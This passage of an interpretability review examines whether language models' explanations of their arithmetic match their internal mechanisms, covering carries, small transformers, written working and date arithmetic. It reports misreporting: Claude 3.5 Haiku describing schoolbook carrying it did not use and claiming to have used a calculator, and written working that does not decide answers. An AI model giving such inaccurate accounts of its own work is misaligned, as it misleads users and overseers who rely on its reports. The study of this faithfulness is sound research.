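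These errors look like failures to carry, but a model that estimated the size of the sum would make many of the same ones. When the tens digits add up to 9, the answer is always close to a multiple of 100, so an estimate that is off by 5 could put 402 below 400 and make the first digit 3. The sum 142+260 would separate the two explanations. It also equals 402, so a rough estimate would be just as likely to get the first digit wrong, but its tens digits add up to 10, so a one-digit lookahead is enough to find the carry. The third row of the table includes sums of this kind, and the high accuracy there favours the lookahead, but the table has no separate figure for them.

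### Swapping the carry

The most direct test is the carry swap in the *MIB* benchmark, which covers Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B. The benchmark's most successful method on Llama, distributed alignment search, adjusts 16 directions in the residual stream until swapping the activity along them between two sums changes the answer as swapping the carry would in the school method.

The method first seemed to find a carry in the middle layers of Llama. This result came from pairs of sums such as 17+75=92 and 11+71=82. Both sums have the tens digits 1 and 7 and an answer ending in 2, but only the first carries, so removing its carry should change 92 to 82.

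But the answers also differ in their tens digit, 9 and 8. Directions that encode only that digit, not the carry, would turn 92 into 82 just as well. The carry and the tens digit change together in all pairs of this kind, so the test cannot distinguish them. *MIB* concludes that the method had probably found the tens digit.

This link does not hold in random pairs. For example, 17+25=42 carries and 30+47=77 does not. Giving the first sum the second's carry should change its answer to 32, while copying the second's tens digit would change it to 72. The swaps failed completely on random pairs, as expected if the directions held the tens digit.

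The benchmark's overall score covers equal numbers of both kinds of pair. A swap that copied only the tens digit would get at least 50%, because it would succeed on every pair designed to isolate the carry. Llama's best layer reached 65%, and Gemma's results were at chance. *MIB* suggests that the models may have no carry variable, or may store one in a form these methods can't isolate.

In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) used a slightly more flexible search on Llama-3.1-8B and found swaps that worked much better. At layer 20, replacing the "carry" in 27+64=91 with the one from 18+11=29, where nothing is carried, could lower the answer to 81, as the school method predicts. But they argue that the model does not use what they found.

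Their search had combined two unrelated directions in the model's activity. One direction separates sums that carry from sums that don't. Moving the activity along the other raises or lowers the answer by 10. The search joined these into a single adjustable quantity, so swapping in the carry from another sum also raised or lowered the answer. The link between the carry and the tens digit came from the researchers' procedure, and they found no sign of it in the model. Sutter and colleagues call this a parasite feature.

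Three results support their reading. First, when they mapped the effect of moving activity around the plane that contains both directions, the direction that separated the sums was at right angles to the one that changed the answer. They could line up the two directions for a feature that another model does use, namely whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural. Second, they could use the carry to shift answers by amounts other than 10, which a real carry would never do. Third, removing the whole plane from Llama's activity reduced its accuracy on two-digit sums only from 99.1% to 98.8%.

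Other interventions have also failed to find a carry in use. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) reports this result for Olmo 3 models and notes that it does not show the carry is absent.

### Small transformers that carry

A transformer can learn to carry if its training demands it. Quirke and Barez (2023), in *Understanding Addition In Transformers*, trained a one-layer model to add five-digit numbers, with each digit as a separate token. They found that its three attention heads did different jobs. To produce the thousands digit, for example:

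- one head adds the two thousands digits and keeps only the last digit of the total
- one head works out whether the hundreds digits make 10 or more, or exactly 9
- one head works out whether the tens digits make 10 or more

The MLP layer then combines these results. Disabling the head that adds the digits raised the model's average error on sums without carries from 0.05 to 3.7, while disabling either of the other heads raised it only to 0.08. The researchers did not test their account of the MLP layer experimentally.

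This model could solve 45+55=100 but was unreliable on 445+555=1000, where a carry has to pass through several columns. It writes the highest digit first, so it has to work out the whole chain of carries before writing anything, and a single layer lacked the capacity to do that.

Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024), in *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers*, solved this with models of two or three layers. They trained 46 of them on addition, subtraction or both, and made long chains of carries much more common in the training data. Of these models, 29 made fewer than 10 mistakes in a million problems. The models that add accurately sort each column into three cases:

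- the digits make 8 or less: no carry (0)
- the digits make 10 or more: a carry (1)
- the digits make exactly 9: uncertain (U), because it depends on the column to the right

The units column is never uncertain, since nothing can carry into it. To settle an uncertain column, the model takes the value of the column to its right:

- combine(X, Y) = Y if X is U, otherwise X

For 147+255, the units column is 1 because 7+5 produces a carry, and the tens column is U because 4+5=9 produces a carry only if it receives one. Combining them gives a carry of 1, so the hundreds digit is 1+2+1=4. Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B often get this combining step wrong.

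Quirke and colleagues tested the carry in four of the models by swapping activity between sums. When a swap changed only the carry that decided a digit, only that digit changed. Swaps between sums with the same carry had no such effect. In a five-digit model, they also kept the 48 of 152 components in their proposed mechanism and set the rest to their average values. The model retained 94% of its accuracy, while random sets of 48 components retained none. Comparable evidence is missing for Llama.

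The small models also show why removing a carry can be a misleading test. Several attention heads deliver the same carry, so disabling any one of them makes little difference. Llama could likewise stay accurate after losing one plane if it kept the carry elsewhere, as Sutter and colleagues acknowledge.

Even these models process the columns from left to right, the reverse of the order taught in school. They mark the uncertain columns and settle them once the later columns are available. A model can therefore carry the one without adding the units first.

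### Why general training may lead elsewhere

The small models are trained only on arithmetic, and their developers filled the training data with difficult carries. The longest carry chains occur in only about 3 of every 10,000 random ten-digit sums. Training mostly on ordinary text puts far less pressure on a model to handle them, because it can get most sums right with a rough estimate and the last digit, or with a one-digit lookahead.

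The range of problems matters too. There are only 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100, but 10 billion sums of two five-digit numbers, far too many for a small model to memorise. A general method such as carrying becomes more useful as the numbers get longer. For short sums, a table of 100 digit pairs and an estimate of size are enough.

Tokenization may also affect which method a model learns. When every digit is a token, the columns are already separate in the input, and an attention head can fetch the two digits it needs. A model that reads and writes whole numbers as single tokens has to separate the digits itself, and it never has to finish one column before writing the next.

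Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B read and write single digits but still fail on carries from two columns away, so separate digits are not enough. This suggests that the training data or the training goal is at least part of the explanation. The small models differ from Llama in size, data and tokens, so comparing them can't show how much each contributes. Quirke and colleagues don't claim that their findings transfer to large models, and they cite the two paths in Claude 3.5 Haiku as an example of a different solution.

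### A verdict on each commitment

**Separate columns are partly present, and the models use them.** The swaps in Llama 3 and OLMo 2 show that some neurons control individual digits of the answer, including the tens digit of three-digit sums, but nobody has shown that these neurons add the digits in their column. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, only the units digit has its own path.

**Some models do not work out the units digit first, and others have not been shown to.** Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B choose the hundreds digit while the units digit is still barely readable, so the schoolbook account is wrong about their order. In Llama-3-8B, the carries from different columns become readable almost together, which leaves the order open. The tests on Claude found a size estimate that does not require the last digit to be worked out first.

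Probes can read a carry in Llama-3-8B, but no experiment has shown that Llama uses it, and no carry has been found in Claude. Attempts to change a carry in Llama-3.1-8B either failed or created a link that the model does not seem to have. These results don't rule out a carry, because a model could store it in several places or in a form that current methods miss. To show that Llama uses a carry, a swap would have to work on random pairs of sums, always change the answer by exactly ten, and rely on activity that the model needs in order to add.

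## Does the schoolbook account become true when the model writes out its steps?

A model asked to add 36 and 59 step by step might write "6+9=15, write 5 and carry 1, 3+5+1=9." The carried 1 is then a token in the text, which it would not be if the model answered in one word. When the model reaches the tens column several forward passes later, its attention heads can copy the 1 from the text, along with the 3 and the 5.

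"I carried the 1" can therefore be false of the one-word answer and true of the worked sum, even when the model, the numbers and the answer are the same. After the worked sum, the sentence describes text that the user and the model can both read, rather than activity that the user cannot see. That text also separates the columns and puts the units first, so it matches all three claims of the schoolbook account.

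A model can write down a carry that doesn't affect its answer. If it could have answered 95 in one forward pass, it might write out the school method and then give the same answer it would have given without it. To show that the model added by carrying, researchers have to hide or change the written carry and see whether the later text changes to match.

Even a model that passes this test follows the school method only from one written line to the next. It still adds digits such as 6 and 9 without writing any steps, possibly by using a lookup or adding angles. The schoolbook account can still be true, because pupils also recall such sums from memory.

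### A model that can carry only on the page

Mohsenvand (2026), in *Sketchpad*, built a system that cannot add correctly without its written carries. It uses Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small open model, with extra training on single steps of arithmetic. In each forward pass, the model sees an image of three cells from one column of a grid: the incoming carry, the top digit and the bottom digit. It sees nothing from earlier passes. It adds 36 and 59 like this:

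- From a blank, 6 and 9, the model outputs 15. An ordinary program writes the 5 below the column and the 1 above the next one.
- From 1, 3 and 5, the model outputs 9.

If someone erased the 1, the model would see a blank, 3 and 5, and would output 8, making the answer 85.

The model can receive only 242 different inputs for a column, so Mohsenvand tested them all, and the model got every one right. A computer-checked proof shows that it therefore adds numbers of any length exactly, as long as the program lays out the columns correctly. The schoolbook account is true of this system by design, although the program, not the model, sets the right-to-left order.

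Ordinary written steps are different because each new token can depend on everything before it. A model could compute the next digit from the original numbers instead of using the carry it wrote down. Mohsenvand also proves that when steps can depend on earlier steps, no finite set of tests can guarantee that a model is right at every length.

### Olmo 3 with and without written steps

Niall Dalton's *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* tests ordinary written steps in Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, an open model with published versions from three successive stages of training. The SFT version learned by imitating sample answers, the DPO version then learned from comparisons between better and worse answers, and the final version learned from problems with checkable answers.

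Dalton gave each version 128 sums of two-digit numbers, 128 of four-digit numbers and 128 of six-digit numbers. Each version answered every sum twice, once with only the answer and once step by step. The table covers the sums for which both responses finished within the length limit:

| Version | Sums compared | Answer only | Step by step |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 383 | 79.1% correct | 84.1% |
| DPO | 312 | 83.3% | 80.8% |
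| Final | 291 | 86.9% | 93.1% |

Only the final version's gain was statistically significant, and Dalton could not show that this gain was larger than the SFT version's. The final version often failed to stop writing, so the comparison includes only 63 of its six-digit sums.

The written steps therefore helped only modestly. Olmo 3 can answer most of these sums without steps, so when it wrote them out and got the right answer, it could have used the steps or the method it uses without them. On harder mathematics, by contrast, erasing open models' written reasoning lowered their scores by 52 to 82 percentage points in *Ceiling of a Task* (2026).

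Dalton also interrupted the written steps at various points and asked for an immediate answer. The models could often answer correctly before any steps, did much worse once the steps had begun, and recovered near the end. The unfinished text clearly affected the models' answers, but they had not necessarily lost the correct one, since a half-finished calculation may make its partial results more likely as the next output.

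### Looking for the carry inside Olmo 3

Dalton trained probes on the SFT and final versions to tell whether a column receives a carry. At the end of the prompt, the probes' accuracy, averaged over layers, was 71% for the SFT version and 74% for the final version. Always guessing the more common case would score 57%. Two-thirds of the way through the written steps, accuracy was 57% and 61%. The probes were much less accurate than those trained on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which were almost perfect, although Dalton's had fewer than 200 training problems.

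Dalton then tried to switch the carry in pairs of four-digit sums where doing so should change only one digit of the answer. A version of distributed alignment search, the method that *MIB* tried on Llama, produced the predicted answer in 1 of 64 pairs for the SFT version and 8 of 64 for the final version, even though it swapped about half of the residual stream's dimensions. Direct patching, which replaced the activity at the eight tokens just before the column's calculation, produced the predicted answer in none of 64 pairs. Pushing the activity along the direction found by the probes had no measurable effect.

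As with Llama, these failures don't rule out a carry that is spread out or stored in a form the methods miss. Dalton adds that the interventions may have targeted the wrong place.

Even a model that relied on its written carries could fail the first test. In that test, the model was continuing written steps that already stated the carry, in lines of the form "write 5 and carry 1". The swap changed the activity at one point but left those words in place, so the model could still read the original carry from the text in later passes.

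### Swapping the written steps

Dalton gave each version the steps written by the others and asked for the final answer. On 77 sums, the final version's steps led to more correct answers than the SFT or DPO version's steps, whichever version read them. The three versions did about equally well when they read the same steps. Training after the SFT stage therefore seems to have improved how the model writes its steps more than how it uses them.

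A separate comparison of 100 shorter sums included ten that the SFT version got wrong when it wrote out its steps, although both it and the final version could answer them correctly without steps. When Dalton supplied the wrong steps, the SFT version repeated the wrong answer on all ten and the final version on seven. In those cases, the written steps overrode a correct answer that the model could otherwise give.

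This shows that the models use the written text, but they may only be copying a total from it. *The Readout Shortcut* (Liu, 2026) found such copying in three models with 1 to 3 billion parameters on word problems. When Liu replaced the right answer in the written steps with a wrong number and left the other steps intact, accuracy fell below 9%. Models with 7 to 8 billion parameters copied more selectively, so Olmo 3 may copy less readily. Written steps can also leave out what decided the answer, as when a model follows a hint without mentioning it.

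### Hiding the carry

Hiding only the statements about a carry tests more directly whether the model uses the stated carry. Dalton took four-digit sums that the final version had started to work out, blocked each version from attending to particular lines, and let it continue from there.

Hiding the line that used the carry, such as "5 + 1 (carry) = 6", did little more damage than hiding a random line. The line before it usually stated the carry too, so Dalton hid both. The table shows how often the complete answer was right:

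| Version | Nothing hidden | Both carry lines hidden | Two random lines hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 92.9% | 57.1% | 89.3% |
| DPO | 78.6% | 60.7% | 71.4% |
| Final | 92.9% | 53.6% | 78.6% |

In the final version, hiding the carry lines also changed the digit in the affected column significantly more often than hiding random lines did. In the SFT version, the difference was within the margin of error.

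This is the best evidence that an ordinary language model uses the carry it has written, but it is incomplete. Hiding the carry lines also changed digits in other columns and made the models less likely to finish, so some of the errors may come from disrupting the sequence of steps rather than from removing the carry. Changing the written 1 to a 0 and checking whether the next digit falls by one would help distinguish these explanations.

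### Writing the units first

Dalton found that the final version's accuracy was 85.9% when it wrote answers in the usual order and 56.9% when it had to write the units digit first. The school method works from right to left, so one might expect a model that uses it to do well in the reversed format. But the two figures come from different sums and include responses with and without written steps, and the reversed format is also unfamiliar.

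Unfamiliarity matters less for a model trained from scratch on reversed answers. In *Shattered Compositionality*, Zhao, Uppaal and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers to add four numbers below 1,000. The models learned to get the leading digit right before the lower ones, even when they had to write the units digit first. They also learned more slowly in that format. A model need not calculate the digits in the order it learns them, but letting it write the units first does not guarantee that it learns the school method.

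### Carrying errors in long sums

Researchers cannot hide lines or patch activity inside most commercial models, but they can look for patterns in the models' mistakes. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) tested several models on 10,000 sums each, with numbers of 1 to 100 digits. They told the models to write only the answer, without visible steps. Some of the models can reason in hidden text before they answer, and Bie and colleagues do not state whether they did so here.

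Most of the mistakes were misalignment errors or close carry errors. In a misalignment error, the model adds as if one number had shifted sideways. For 555,555+123,456, it might treat the second number as 1,234,560 and answer 1,790,115 instead of 679,011. In a close carry error, the model carries from a column that totals 9, or fails to carry from a column that totals 10.

| Model | Share of mistakes of these two kinds | More common kind |
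|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 87.9% | Close carry |
| GPT-5 | 62.9% | Misalignment |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92.4% | Misalignment |

The close carry errors fit the school method less well than they seem to, though both kinds of error look like slips in it. A pupil could forget to carry as easily when a column adds up to 15 as when it adds up to 10. The models' carrying errors were concentrated in columns totalling 9 or 10, as if the models had only estimated whether the total reached ten. These totals include any carry from the right, so they also cover many of the columns where Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B went wrong because they did not look far enough ahead.

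Bie and colleagues found that a simple formula often came close to describing these errors. If a model has the same chance p of going wrong at every close carry, then for a sum with n of them:

- chance of a right answer = (1 − p)ⁿ

If a model had a hypothetical 2% chance of getting each close carry wrong, it would get about 74% of sums with 15 close carries right. The formula fitted Gemma 3 27B best. Several other models made fewer errors at the last close carry than the formula predicts.

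### Making a model follow a set procedure

Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1 with their reasoning turned on, so these models could write steps before answering. The researchers predicted how accuracy should fall as the numbers get longer. They assumed that small errors build up and that the answer goes wrong when their combined size passes a threshold:

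- accuracy = the probability that E₁² + E₂² + ... + E_q² is below the threshold

Each E is a random error whose typical size grows in proportion to the number of digits, and q is roughly the number of directions in which the model can err. Accuracy should stay near 100% for short numbers and then fall smoothly as the numbers get longer.

Flash and DeepSeek R1 followed such a curve on ordinary addition, but Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy was erratic. Raju and Netrapalli suspected that it was using different methods for numbers of different lengths. They therefore gave the models a fixed procedure and avoided the word "addition". For 36+59, the procedure would run as follows:

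1. Reverse the digits of each number and pair them: (6, 9) and (3, 5).
2. Add each pair, giving 15 and 8.
3. Keep the 5 and carry the 1 into the 8, giving 5 and 9.
4. Reverse the digits, giving 95.

When the models had to write out the result of every step, all three now followed the predicted curve, including Gemini 2.5 Pro. This supports the idea that Gemini had not been using one consistent method before. If so, no single account of how it added could be true of every sum.

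The evidence is indirect, though, because the researchers scored only the final answers and did not check whether each written carry determined the next digit. The best fit for Gemini 2.5 Pro also gave a q of 0.56, which is hard to interpret as a number of directions.

### Newer models

Models released later in 2026 make far fewer mistakes. On October 31, 2026, Mohsenvand tested three of them with reasoning set to high, on 20 sums of each length:

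| Model | 10, 30 and 100 digits | 300 digits | 1,000 digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 60 of 60 | 18 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 60 of 60 | 19 of 20 | 17 of 20 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 60 of 60 | 18 of 20 | 9 of 20 |

Most of Gemini's failures came from running out of tokens. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 finished every answer, and their wrong answers looked just like their correct ones.

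Each model could write up to 32,768 tokens, about 32 for each column of a 1,000-digit sum, which is enough to write down every carry. Mohsenvand scored only the final answers, so the results do not show whether the models did this or used another method, such as adding several digits at a time.

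## Does the mismatch extend to multiplication and other arithmetic?

Nobody appears to have repeated the 36+59 test for multiplication by asking a model how it found a product and then tracing what it did. In the closest study, *Making LLMs Say What They Think* (Hong, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026), four open models wrote out long multiplication before answering. When the written working was consistent, it still did not determine the answer in 23% to 49% of cases, depending on the model. Researchers have also found models adding internally to answer questions about months and dates, but have not compared this with the models' explanations.

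### The school method for 23×47

To multiply 23 by 47, a pupil first multiplies 23 by 7, which gives 161, and then by 4, which gives 92. The 4 stands for 40, so the pupil shifts the second row one place to the left, making it 920. Adding the rows gives 1,081.

A model that gave this explanation would be committed to three claims:

- Partial products: it worked out 7×23 and 4×23.
- A place shift: it treated the 4 as 40, turning 92 into 920.
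- A final addition: it got the answer by adding 161 and 920.

There is another method that uses the same products of single digits but never forms the two rows. It adds up each column of the answer directly:

| Column | Digit products | Total | Carry in | Digit written | Carry out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 3×7 | 21 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Tens | 2×7 + 3×4 | 26 | 2 | 8 | 2 |
| Hundreds | 2×4 | 8 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
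| Thousands | none | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Finding digit products inside a model would not be enough to confirm the school account, because the partial products 161 and 920 do not appear in this table. The middle digits are a better test than the outer ones, because the last digit of 1,081 depends only on the 3 and the 7, and a rough estimate, 20×50=1,000, is enough to suggest the first.

### The helix outside addition

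The Clock algorithm adds numbers by adding angles, which does not produce a product. The number representations it relies on also seem to matter less outside addition. Kantamneni and Tegmark repeated their GPT-J patching test on five other tasks. As before, the figures show how much each version of a number's representation raised the score of the right answer:

| Task | Full activity | PCA | Helix | Polynomial |
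|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 6.13 | 7.21 | 3.09 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 6.16 | 7.05 | 2.93 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 6.65 | 5.16 | 4.84 |
| a ÷ 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 5.24 | 4.55 | 4.55 |
| Remainder of a ÷ 2 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.11 | 0.88 |
| Solve x − a = 0 | 6.70 | 4.77 | 4.56 | 2.98 |

Results for subtraction are similar to those for addition. In multiplication, the helix achieves only 66% of the effect of the full activity, compared with 86% in addition, and it barely outperforms the polynomial. In division, the polynomial performs as well as the helix. Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude that models may use additional structure in their number representations for some tasks.

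These results describe how GPT-J stores one number that it is about to multiply by a constant, but not how it would combine two numbers such as 23 and 47. Nikankin and colleagues found heuristic neurons for all four operations. As with addition, many of these neurons promote an answer, and identifying them doesn't explain how the model worked it out.

### Small transformers that multiply

More is known about small transformers trained only to multiply. In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) trained a two-layer model to multiply pairs of four-digit numbers. When the training data contained only questions and answers, the model got about 81% of individual digits right but less than 1% of whole answers. It quickly learned the two lowest digits and the highest one, but never learned four of the middle digits. A 12-layer model did no better.

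The two-layer model reached 100% accuracy when its training data at first included written working in the style of the school method. For 12×34, the working would list 48, 360 and their running total, 408. The researchers then removed the working a few tokens at a time until the model answered without writing any steps.

The trained model seems to have reorganised this method. In its first layer, attention heads each pick out a pair of digits, one from each number, and store information about the pair at an earlier token position. When the model is about to write a digit of the answer, heads in the second layer retrieve the pairs that belong to that column. This looks more like the column table above than adding 161 and 920, although the training data contained the rows.

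A probe could read each column's total, including the carry, much more accurately from this model than from the one that failed. Bai and colleagues also trained a new model to predict these totals as it wrote the answer, and it reached 99% accuracy without seeing any written working, so the totals are clearly useful for learning to multiply. But the researchers did not change a stored product to see whether the answer would change, so the evidence that the model uses partial products comes mainly from its attention patterns.

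In *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable*, Satariyan, Cousin and Biau (2026) did intervene on the carry. They trained six-layer transformers on the same kind of problem, again without written working. The best model got 89% of answers right when there was a space between digits, while a model trained without spaces got 1%.

The model predicts each answer digit from the space before it. Satariyan and colleagues found that the activity at that space represents the carry into the digit's column as an angle on a ring. This carry can be as large as 30 in their problems, but it is only 0 or 1 when adding two numbers.

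They then replaced the activity at that position with activity from another problem that had the same or nearly the same column total before the carry, but a different carry. For the thousands digit, a swap just before the last layer changed the answer to match the new carry in 84% of cases. When they varied the difference between the two carries, the digit shifted by the right amount in 95 to 100% of cases.

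The swaps worked only partly for three of the other columns. Because the column totals were matched, the position might hold the total with the carry already added, rather than the carry alone. Even so, no experiment on Llama's addition has produced comparable evidence that it uses a carry. Satariyan and colleagues note that large language models never trained on a format that gives the carry its own position, so their result shows what a transformer can learn but doesn't show what Llama or Claude does.

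Models also learn the digits in a different order from the one taught in school. Zhao and colleagues trained transformers to multiply 40-digit numbers by a single digit. The models learned the answer from both ends at once, whichever order they had to write it in. *Explaining and Tuning Transformer-based LLMs in Arithmetic Tasks with Human Strategies* (2026) divides the same kind of problem into human-style subtasks, such as making a carry, and finds that transformers learn each answer digit semi-independently. Because the paper takes its subtasks from the way people multiply, this finding is weak evidence that the models work the same way.

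### Written products that don't decide the answer

Hong and colleagues tested whether models use the partial products they write. They told each model to solve two-digit multiplications in a fixed format, writing the two partial products, adding them, and then stating the answer. They then changed one partial product before the model wrote the total.

For 23×47, Hong and colleagues might change the partial product 23×7 from 161 to 164. A model that adds the written partial products should then answer 1,084. If it still answers 1,081, it must have found the answer another way, which they call direct recall.

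For the three smaller models, they used the results to train a probe that classified new problems. They also checked whether each model's written products added up to its stated answer:

| Model | Working adds up and decides the answer | Working adds up but doesn't decide the answer | Second group as a share of all working that adds up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 12.2% | 7.9% | 39% |
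| Gemma-2-9B | 54.4% | 15.8% | 23% |
| Qwen3-8B | 58.4% | 23.6% | 29% |
| Qwen3-14B | 42.0% | 40.3% | 49% |

The figures for direct recall are probably too high, because the researchers also counted cases where a model tried to add the changed product but made an error. A second method, based on how much the model attended to the written products, agreed with the first on only 65 to 78% of problems.

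Qwen3-14B was more accurate than Qwen3-8B but relied less on its written steps. This makes sense if a model that can find the product in one forward pass needs those steps less, though two models are too few to establish a trend.

Llama often had the opposite problem. In 26% of its answers, the probe indicated that it was adding the two written products, but the total it wrote was wrong. Hong and colleagues count these cases as mismatches because the written sum is incorrect, but the working still correctly describes the model's method.

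The models in this study wrote their working before the answer, in a format that the prompt required, and never wrote that they had used it, so the working is not a self-report. But a reader would naturally take it as an explanation of how the models got the answer, and for many problems that would be a mistake.

### Which method a model expects to read about

Balter, Jerzak and Jerzak (2026), in *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs*, tried to infer a model's preferred method without asking it or looking inside. They gave two Qwen3-VL models a multiplication problem followed by a short description of a method, and measured how well the model predicted each token of the description. They then compared this with a neutral text:

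- score = average loss on the description − average loss on the neutral text

Loss is higher when the model gives the actual next token a lower probability. A negative score therefore means that the model found the description easier to predict than the neutral text. The descriptions covered three methods:

| Method | Example | Score, 30B model | Score, 235B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decomposition | 47×36 = 40×36 + 7×36 | −0.51 | +1.47 |
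| Rounding and adjusting | 49×51 = 50² − 1 | −0.44 | +1.88 |
| Columns | Digit by digit, with carries | −0.44 | +2.34 |

Decomposition had the lowest score in both models, and also when the problem appeared as an image. But the margin was tiny in the smaller model, and the larger model predicted all three descriptions less well than the neutral text.

The researchers wrote the descriptions and the model never said how it had multiplied, so this method does not produce a self-report. It also uses only the probabilities that the model assigns to text, so it doesn't reveal the mechanism. A model might assign a high probability to a description because similar explanations are common in its training data. Balter and colleagues accept that the scores measure how compatible a description is with the model, not which algorithm the model runs.

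The researchers chose each problem to suit one method, such as 49×51 for rounding. The description with the lowest loss matched the intended method only 28 to 34% of the time, about as often as guessing among three methods would, which is another reason to doubt that the scores show how the models multiply.

They also trained the models to write out each method. Across both models, this turned 230 right answers into wrong ones and corrected only 5. Training on the general style of written reasoning, without any particular method, did similar damage, so the errors don't show that the models normally multiply in some other way.

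Even if models reliably preferred decomposition, that would be little evidence for or against the claim that they use the school method, because the school method also decomposes the problem. A pupil multiplying 23×47 writes 161 and 920 in rows, which are the same products as in 23×7 + 23×40.

### Six months after August

To find the month six months after August, Llama-3.1-8B adds 6 and 8, then converts 14 to February, all in one forward pass. It doesn't count through the calendar from September to February, though that would be a natural method. When Feucht and colleagues copied the model's internal result for this question into an ordinary addition prompt, the model usually answered 14 or 114.

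They also copied in the other direction: putting the result of 6+8 into a month question made the model answer February. Across many different sums, this produced the expected month about as often as the model normally answers month questions correctly. It also worked for weekdays and hours, with at least 40% accuracy.

Feucht and colleagues call the extra 100 in some of the answers an echo. It may arise because month questions never need a hundreds digit, since the largest sum in their tests was 36. If the internal result does not specify a hundreds digit, an addition prompt could turn it into either 14 or 114.

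Sums that lead to the same month, such as 3 and 15 for March, also produced different numbers when copied into addition. A model that had counted along the calendar would have reached March in both cases without needing to represent 3 or 15.

The model's mistakes also fit this account. It was always right when the sum was 12 or less, as in three months after June, but only 55% of the time when the sum was larger. If it were moving around a circle of months, going past December should be no harder than any other step. When it got a month wrong, copying its internal result into an addition prompt still gave the correct sum (30 for twenty months after October, for example) in 63% of tests. Many of the errors therefore arise after the addition, when the model converts the sum to a month.

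Llama represents the months on a circle at the token where the month appears. At the last token, where it computes the answer, a circle of months becomes readable only in layers 22 to 25, after the addition in layer 18. Of the 28 neurons in layer 18 that do much of the computation for ordinary sums, 16 are also important for months and 15 for weekdays.

The account fits weekdays less well, because the copied results make sense only if Monday counts as 5 instead of 1, and Feucht and colleagues cannot explain why. They studied one model and only questions about counting forwards, and did not trace how the model converts 14 to February.

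They also did not ask Llama to explain its answers. An explanation that it counted through the months would be wrong about its method, as Claude's explanation was for 36+59. But an explanation that August is month 8, that 8+6=14 and that 14 means February would be right about the addition. So the kind of simple explanation a person might give can be accurate for one calculation and inaccurate for another.

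### Addition in dates and tables

Claude 3.5 Haiku also adds when it hasn't been asked for a sum. Lindsey and colleagues looked for other texts that activate _6+_9, the lookup feature it uses for 36+59. In one, a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, the feature activates just before the year of publication. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so a volume's year is 1959 plus its number, which gives 1995 for volume 36.

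Claude appears to have calculated the year in the reference rather than memorised it. The attribution graph contained several of the features Claude uses for ordinary sums, along with features for when the journal was founded. When the researchers replaced the _6+_9 feature with the feature for two numbers ending in 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998, as expected, since 9+9 ends in 8.

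The same feature was active in a table of astronomical measurements. Earlier measurements had lasted 38 or 39 minutes and the current one had started at minute 6, so Claude predicted that it would end at minute 45. The feature was also active in a table of costs, where the next figure after $26,880 was $35,820. The evidence for these two cases is weaker because it shows only that the feature was active where addition would help predict the next number.

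Claude correctly evaluated "(4 + 5) * 3" as 27, with the sum as an intermediate step. The features for 4+5 push the model towards answering 9. Other features respond to the multiplication in the expression and help the model use the 9 to reach 27. The usual explanation, that 4+5=9 and 9×3=27, would therefore broadly match the graph. Lindsey and colleagues did not report asking Claude for an explanation in any of these cases.

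### Where both sides are known

To show a mismatch, researchers need the model's explanation and evidence about its mechanism for the same calculation. For most operations, they have only the evidence about the mechanism:

| Calculation | Evidence about the mechanism | Model's explanation | Compared in the same model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36+59, Claude 3.5 Haiku | Size estimate and last-digit lookup | School method | Yes, and they differ |
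| Cosine of a large number, Claude 3.5 Haiku | No sign of a real calculation | Said it used a calculator | Yes, and they differ |
| Two-digit multiplication, four open models | Whether the answer depends on the written products | Working in a required format | Partly, since the working is not a self-report |
| Four-digit multiplication, small transformers | Digit pairs in one model, a carry in another | None, as they were trained only on arithmetic | No |
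| Subtraction and division, open models | Number representations and heuristic neurons | Not tested | No |
| Months, weekdays and hours, Llama-3.1-8B | Ordinary addition, then conversion | Not tested | No |
| Journal dates and (4+5)×3, Claude 3.5 Haiku | Reused addition features | Not tested | No |

The method-preference study of Qwen3-VL is not in the table because it provides neither kind of evidence.

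The month questions may be the easiest gap to fill, because Llama's weights are public and it is easy to tell whether an explanation describes counting through the calendar or adding month numbers. Researchers would first need to check that a version of Llama trained for conversation still uses the same addition step.

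## Why would a model misreport its arithmetic, and could it learn to report it?

Claude 3.5 Haiku probably misdescribed its addition because it learned to explain sums from human text, while nothing in its training described how it adds. Models can learn to report some facts about themselves, such as how much weight they give to ceiling height when choosing a home, but the studies that show this did not test arithmetic.

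Anyone can ask a newer model how it added 36 and 59, but Claude 3.5 Haiku still appears to be the only model for which researchers have published both the model's explanation and evidence from inside the model.

### What newer models have read

Newer models are also harder to test. Anthropic published its finding in March 2025, many people have retold it, and their retellings can end up in the training data of later models. ByteByteGo's newsletter article *How Anthropic’s Claude Thinks* describes both Claude's explanation and the two paths found inside the model. A commenter in *does 1025 modulo 57 equal 59*, a forum discussion of remainders, also mentions the "two paths" that Claude uses to add.

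If a model trained on such text reports that it estimated 36+59 as about 92 and separately worked out that the answer ends in 5, it might have some access to its own calculation, or it might be repeating training text about Claude. Both retellings call the model just "Claude", so a later Claude model could apply the description to itself even if it adds differently. The newsletter also states as fact that there was no carrying, which is more than the attribution graph can show, and a model could repeat that too.

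Researchers can avoid this problem by studying models whose training data ends before March 2025, such as the Llama 3 models that Meta released in 2024. They can also give a model a property that no text could describe, then ask the model about it. Text still influences the older models, though, because their training data includes many explanations of the school method.

### Learning to add and learning to explain

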